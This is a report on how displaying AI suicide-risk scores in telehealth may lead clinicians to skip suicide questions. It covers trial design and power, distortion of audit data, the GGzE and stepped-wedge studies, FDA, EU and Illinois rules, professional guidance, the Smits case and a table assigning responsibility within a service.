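These numbers count only sessions with low-scoring patients, because the service expects displacement there. If 80% of patients have low scores, each group needs about 478 sessions to include 382 with low scores. A trial of that size could easily miss a fall of five percentage points, so finding "no significant difference" wouldn't show that the score is harmless.

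The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption that the service can replace with an estimate from the silent period. If clinicians' habits differ so much that the ICC is 0.20, the trial needs about 941 sessions per group. Adding sessions for the same clinicians helps less than adding clinicians. With an ICC of 0.05, five times as many sessions per clinician would reduce the number of clinicians needed in each group only from 20 to about 12. The formulas are also less reliable with so few clinicians, so a statistician would probably add more clinicians.

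A service with eight clinicians can't run this trial alone. It could join with other customers of the same vendor, or ask whether the vendor has already run one. Otherwise, it has to rely on comparing the silent period with the launch and on a sample of recordings.

### Unasked questions distort audits and later models

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 low-scoring patients have suicidal thoughts and would disclose them if asked. If clinicians ask 90% of the 1,000, they would record about 45 disclosures. If seeing the score leads them to ask only 60%, they would record about 30. An auditor who counts each disclosure by a low-scoring patient as an error in the score would then find a third fewer errors. The vendor could in good faith present this as an improvement, although neither the score nor the patients have changed.

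The problem gets worse if developers train the next model on these records and treat a missing answer as "no suicidal thoughts". The new model will then underestimate the risk for similar patients and may give them even lower scores. If those scores lead clinicians to ask even fewer of these patients about suicidal thoughts, the next set of records will be more misleading.

Auditors can partly correct for this by dividing disclosures by the number of patients asked. In the example, 45 out of 900 and 30 out of 600 both come to 5%. The correction works only if clinicians skip patients roughly at random. If they mainly skip those who seem well, the patients they ask will not be typical.

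*Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), by Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, shows how uneven these records can be. The study followed a team building a suicide risk model at GGzE, a Dutch mental health institution that treats about 17,000 patients a year. The team used the records of 5,044 patients to predict suicides and suicide attempts within a month among people in hospital with severe mental illness.

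GGzE's protocol required staff to complete a suicide questionnaire with every patient at least once a year, but the team found a recent one in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that their colleagues often completed it only for patients they already thought were at risk. Questionnaires were missing more often for patients under 18 than for older patients, but the two groups had similar rates of suicide incidents, so a missing questionnaire was poor evidence that a patient was safe.

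Clinicians considered the questionnaire the most promising source of predictors. But the team used other data available for all patients, because a model built on the questionnaire might have worked poorly for patients who had never completed it.

The team also had trouble counting the incidents. Two internal sources gave different totals, partly because one contained only severe cases, and clinical experts thought the numbers were too low. When the team searched clinicians' daily notes for unreported incidents, the software picked up phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and a standard template question about suicidality. A telehealth service that audits its screening by searching notes for the word "suicide" would have the same problem.

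Hummel and colleagues report that clinical experts, including the medical director, rejected a proposal to save time by giving the questionnaire only to patients whom the algorithm flagged. The experts suggested that the software instead prompt staff to complete a questionnaire if the tone of a patient's notes worsened and there was no recent one on file. The team accepted this suggestion, which uses the software only to add questionnaires.

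GGzE had not yet used the algorithm in patient care, so the study can't show a model distorting its own future data. It does support the argument's first step, that records of suicide questions partly reflect which patients clinicians were already worried about. The study covers only one institution, and the researchers learned of clinicians' views mainly through the development team.

Records can also make a good model look worse than it is, because a high score that helps a clinician prevent an attempt will look like a false alarm. A service can limit both distortions by continuing to ask every patient about suicide and by recording "not asked" as missing information.

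### The stepped-wedge trial in three health systems

Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial much larger than a single telehealth service could run. It adds the suicide risk model by Simon and colleagues to behavioural health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. The three systems have 53 such clinics, and the researchers expected about 395,000 patients and more than a million visits over two and a half years.

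In a stepped-wedge trial, all clinics start without the intervention and adopt it in a random order. Here, the clinics switch in three waves, three to six months apart. Researchers can compare each clinic with its own earlier results and with clinics that haven't switched yet, which helps separate the model's effect from changes over time. Stumbo and colleagues concede that the design is less rigorous than a true cluster-randomised trial. They chose it because health system leaders didn't want to keep some clinics waiting longer than necessary.

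The primary outcome is the rate of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The researchers will also measure how many patients complete a C-SSRS, receive follow-up care or need emergency treatment. Clinicians will answer surveys before the model is introduced and six months afterwards.

The protocol, published in April 2025, gave July 2025 as the expected end of enrolment. On that timetable, the 180-day follow-up would have ended around January 2026. Readers can look for results under the trial's registration number, NCT06060535.

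In the protocol, the researchers expect a suicide attempt rate of 0.6% within 90 days and more than 80% power to detect an absolute difference of 1.5%, but a rate of 0.6% can't fall by 1.5 percentage points. The 1.5-point figure might make sense for flagged patients alone, since their attempt rate is much higher, but the researchers don't present it that way. Until they clarify this, it's hard to judge whether the trial could detect a realistic reduction in attempts.

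The trial is not well suited to detecting displacement either. The model flags the 4% to 5% of patients at highest estimated risk and shows nothing for the rest, so the trial doesn't test the effect of a reassuring label. It could show whether clinicians treat the absence of a flag as reassurance, but only if the researchers report C-SSRS completion separately for unflagged patients. A fall in that group might not show in the planned overall figure.

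If 4,500 of 100,000 patients have a flag and C-SSRS completion among them rises from 40% to 60%, clinicians complete 900 more assessments. If completion among the other 95,500 falls from 8% to 7.1%, clinicians complete about 860 fewer, and the total hardly changes. The researchers could probably calculate these changes from their data, because they also plan to use records from before clinicians saw any flags. They would still miss questions that clinicians asked without completing the form.

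### When a score counts as a medical device in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Congress exempted other decision-support software in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on which software is exempt. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), this guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. FDA reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction (FDA, 2026). The guidance interprets a binding statute but is not itself legally binding.

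Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body. A depression-risk score based on the sound of a patient's voice may well fail here, since FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from recordings of coughs or speech as a device.
- It displays or analyses medical information about the patient, such as symptoms or test results. Questionnaire answers would normally qualify.
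- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. FDA includes psychologists and clinical social workers among these professionals. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients doesn't meet this condition.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

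Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the last. The discussion covers both omission and commission errors. To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language which data the software uses and how they validated it, and that the output identify missing data. A notice that question 9 was "not asked" comes much closer to this than a green label with no explanation, which falls well short.

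FDA also says that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the last condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. It is more lenient towards a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems than towards one that predicts whether they will occur in the next 24 hours. By analogy, a 90-day suicide risk model is more likely to be exempt than an alarm for immediate danger, although a vendor would need legal advice on its own product.

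These rules determine what a vendor must do before selling the software, but not which patients a clinician should ask about suicide. A product could comply with them and still lead clinicians to ask fewer patients.

### The EU AI Act and Illinois law

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains that the Act classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

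These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. A service could meet Article 14 by training its clinicians about automation bias without ever counting how many patients they ask about suicide.

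Illinois restricts therapists more tightly. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. They must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. The law also bars them from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

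That last ban could easily cover a score that infers depression from a patient's voice or writing. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that only adds up PHQ-9 answers, so a service with patients in Illinois needs legal advice before it displays either kind of score. The law doesn't require anyone to ask about suicide, so a service that removed its score to comply could still have clinicians who don't ask.

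### What professional guidance expects of therapists

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) specifically addresses AI that assesses the risk of self-harm. The letter, written jointly for the state's licensing division, is guidance and not law. A Kansas licensing board hosts it on its website.

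The letter warns that therapists may miss chances to intervene when an AI tool gives a false negative, and that they may trust its assessment over their own. It says therapists should be able to assess suicide risk without the tool, in case it fails or a patient opts out. They should also learn how often the tool misses patients and whether its developers tested it on patients like theirs. They should keep checking, because a software update can change how well the tool works.

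An individual therapist may struggle to do all this. She can ask a vendor for its tool's false negative rate, but she can't easily tell whether the vendor measured it properly, and she sees too few patients to measure it herself. The telehealth service is better able to do both.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also recommends that therapists get patients' consent before recording or transcribing sessions, which would apply to the recordings in an audit. It also recommends telling patients when AI writes their notes or generates treatment recommendations. A risk score alone isn't clearly either of these, but telling patients about it seems sensible because the office also says in its letter that patients must be able to refuse any use of AI in their care.

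The American Psychological Association takes a similar position in its 2025 ethical guidance on AI. It holds psychologists responsible for their final decisions and tells them not to rely blindly on AI recommendations. Under either document, a low score would be a weak excuse for a psychologist who didn't ask about suicide.

### What a court might make of a missed screen

*Legal Foreseeability and Suicidal and Homicidal Risks* (Pauselli and Cipriano, 2024) summarises *Smits v. Park Nicollet Health Services* (2022), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the care of a 45-year-old outpatient with severe depression. In the summer of 2015, he repeatedly told clinicians that he had no suicidal thoughts, but on the PHQ-9 he reported thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead on several days. His total scores were 20 or higher, in the severe range. That September, he killed his wife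 and three children and then himself.

The court held that mental health providers owe outpatients reasonable care even without full control over what they do. It rejected the clinic's argument that it had no duty to prevent the suicide of a patient who was not in its custody. The court found no such duty to the patient's family, because the clinic could not have foreseen the killings. The court was deciding whether a duty existed, so it didn't rule on whether the clinic had been negligent.

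The case matters to telehealth services, whose patients are almost never in their custody, even though it did not involve an automated score and the clinicians had asked the man about suicide. A service in Minnesota could not defend itself just by pointing out that the patient was at home. The case also shows how a disagreement between a form and an interview can become part of a lawsuit. A low score on the dashboard would give lawyers something else to compare with the patient's own answers.

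*Smits* doesn't settle how a court would treat a clinician who relied on a low score. Gitau describes accountability for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as legally unresolved, with possible claims against the clinician, the developer and the institution. A service should ask its lawyer or insurer about more recent rulings, particularly in the states where its patients live.

Pauselli and Cipriano describe the legal standard for suicide risk assessment as ambiguous, and they advise clinicians to follow local standards of care and document their work thoroughly. They also warn that fear of lawsuits can shape care more than patients' needs do. For example, if a service punishes every "not asked" entry, its clinicians may start recording "no suicidal thoughts" for patients they never asked.

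### Who answers for what inside the service

A service can assign responsibility without waiting for the courts. The arrangement proposed here makes someone with the power to fix each kind of failure responsible for it. It is a management tool, and a court might divide liability quite differently.

| What went wrong | Who answers for it | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The intake form left out the suicide questions | The person who approved the form | Test forms completed as a patient with no symptoms |
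| One clinician often doesn't ask | The clinician and her supervisor | Her recorded reasons, her workload and her colleagues' rates |
| Many clinicians ask less often after the score appears | The clinical lead who approved the display | The share asked in each score band, with and without the score |
| An update changed the score or its cutoff | The vendor, and the person who accepted the update | Version dates, cutoffs and the share of patients in each band |

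A supervisor can deal with a single clinician who has stopped asking about suicide. If twenty clinicians have stopped, the display or the schedule is a more likely cause than twenty separate lapses, and disciplining the clinicians would leave that cause in place.

The service needs several contract terms from the vendor to make this work, and they are easier to get before signing. The vendor should give notice before it changes the model or the cutoff, and disclose how many patients with the outcome fall below that cutoff. The software should log when each clinician saw the score, so that an investigator can tell whether she saw "low" before or after deciding not to ask. The clinical lead also needs to be able to hide the score from every dashboard on the same day, without waiting for the vendor.
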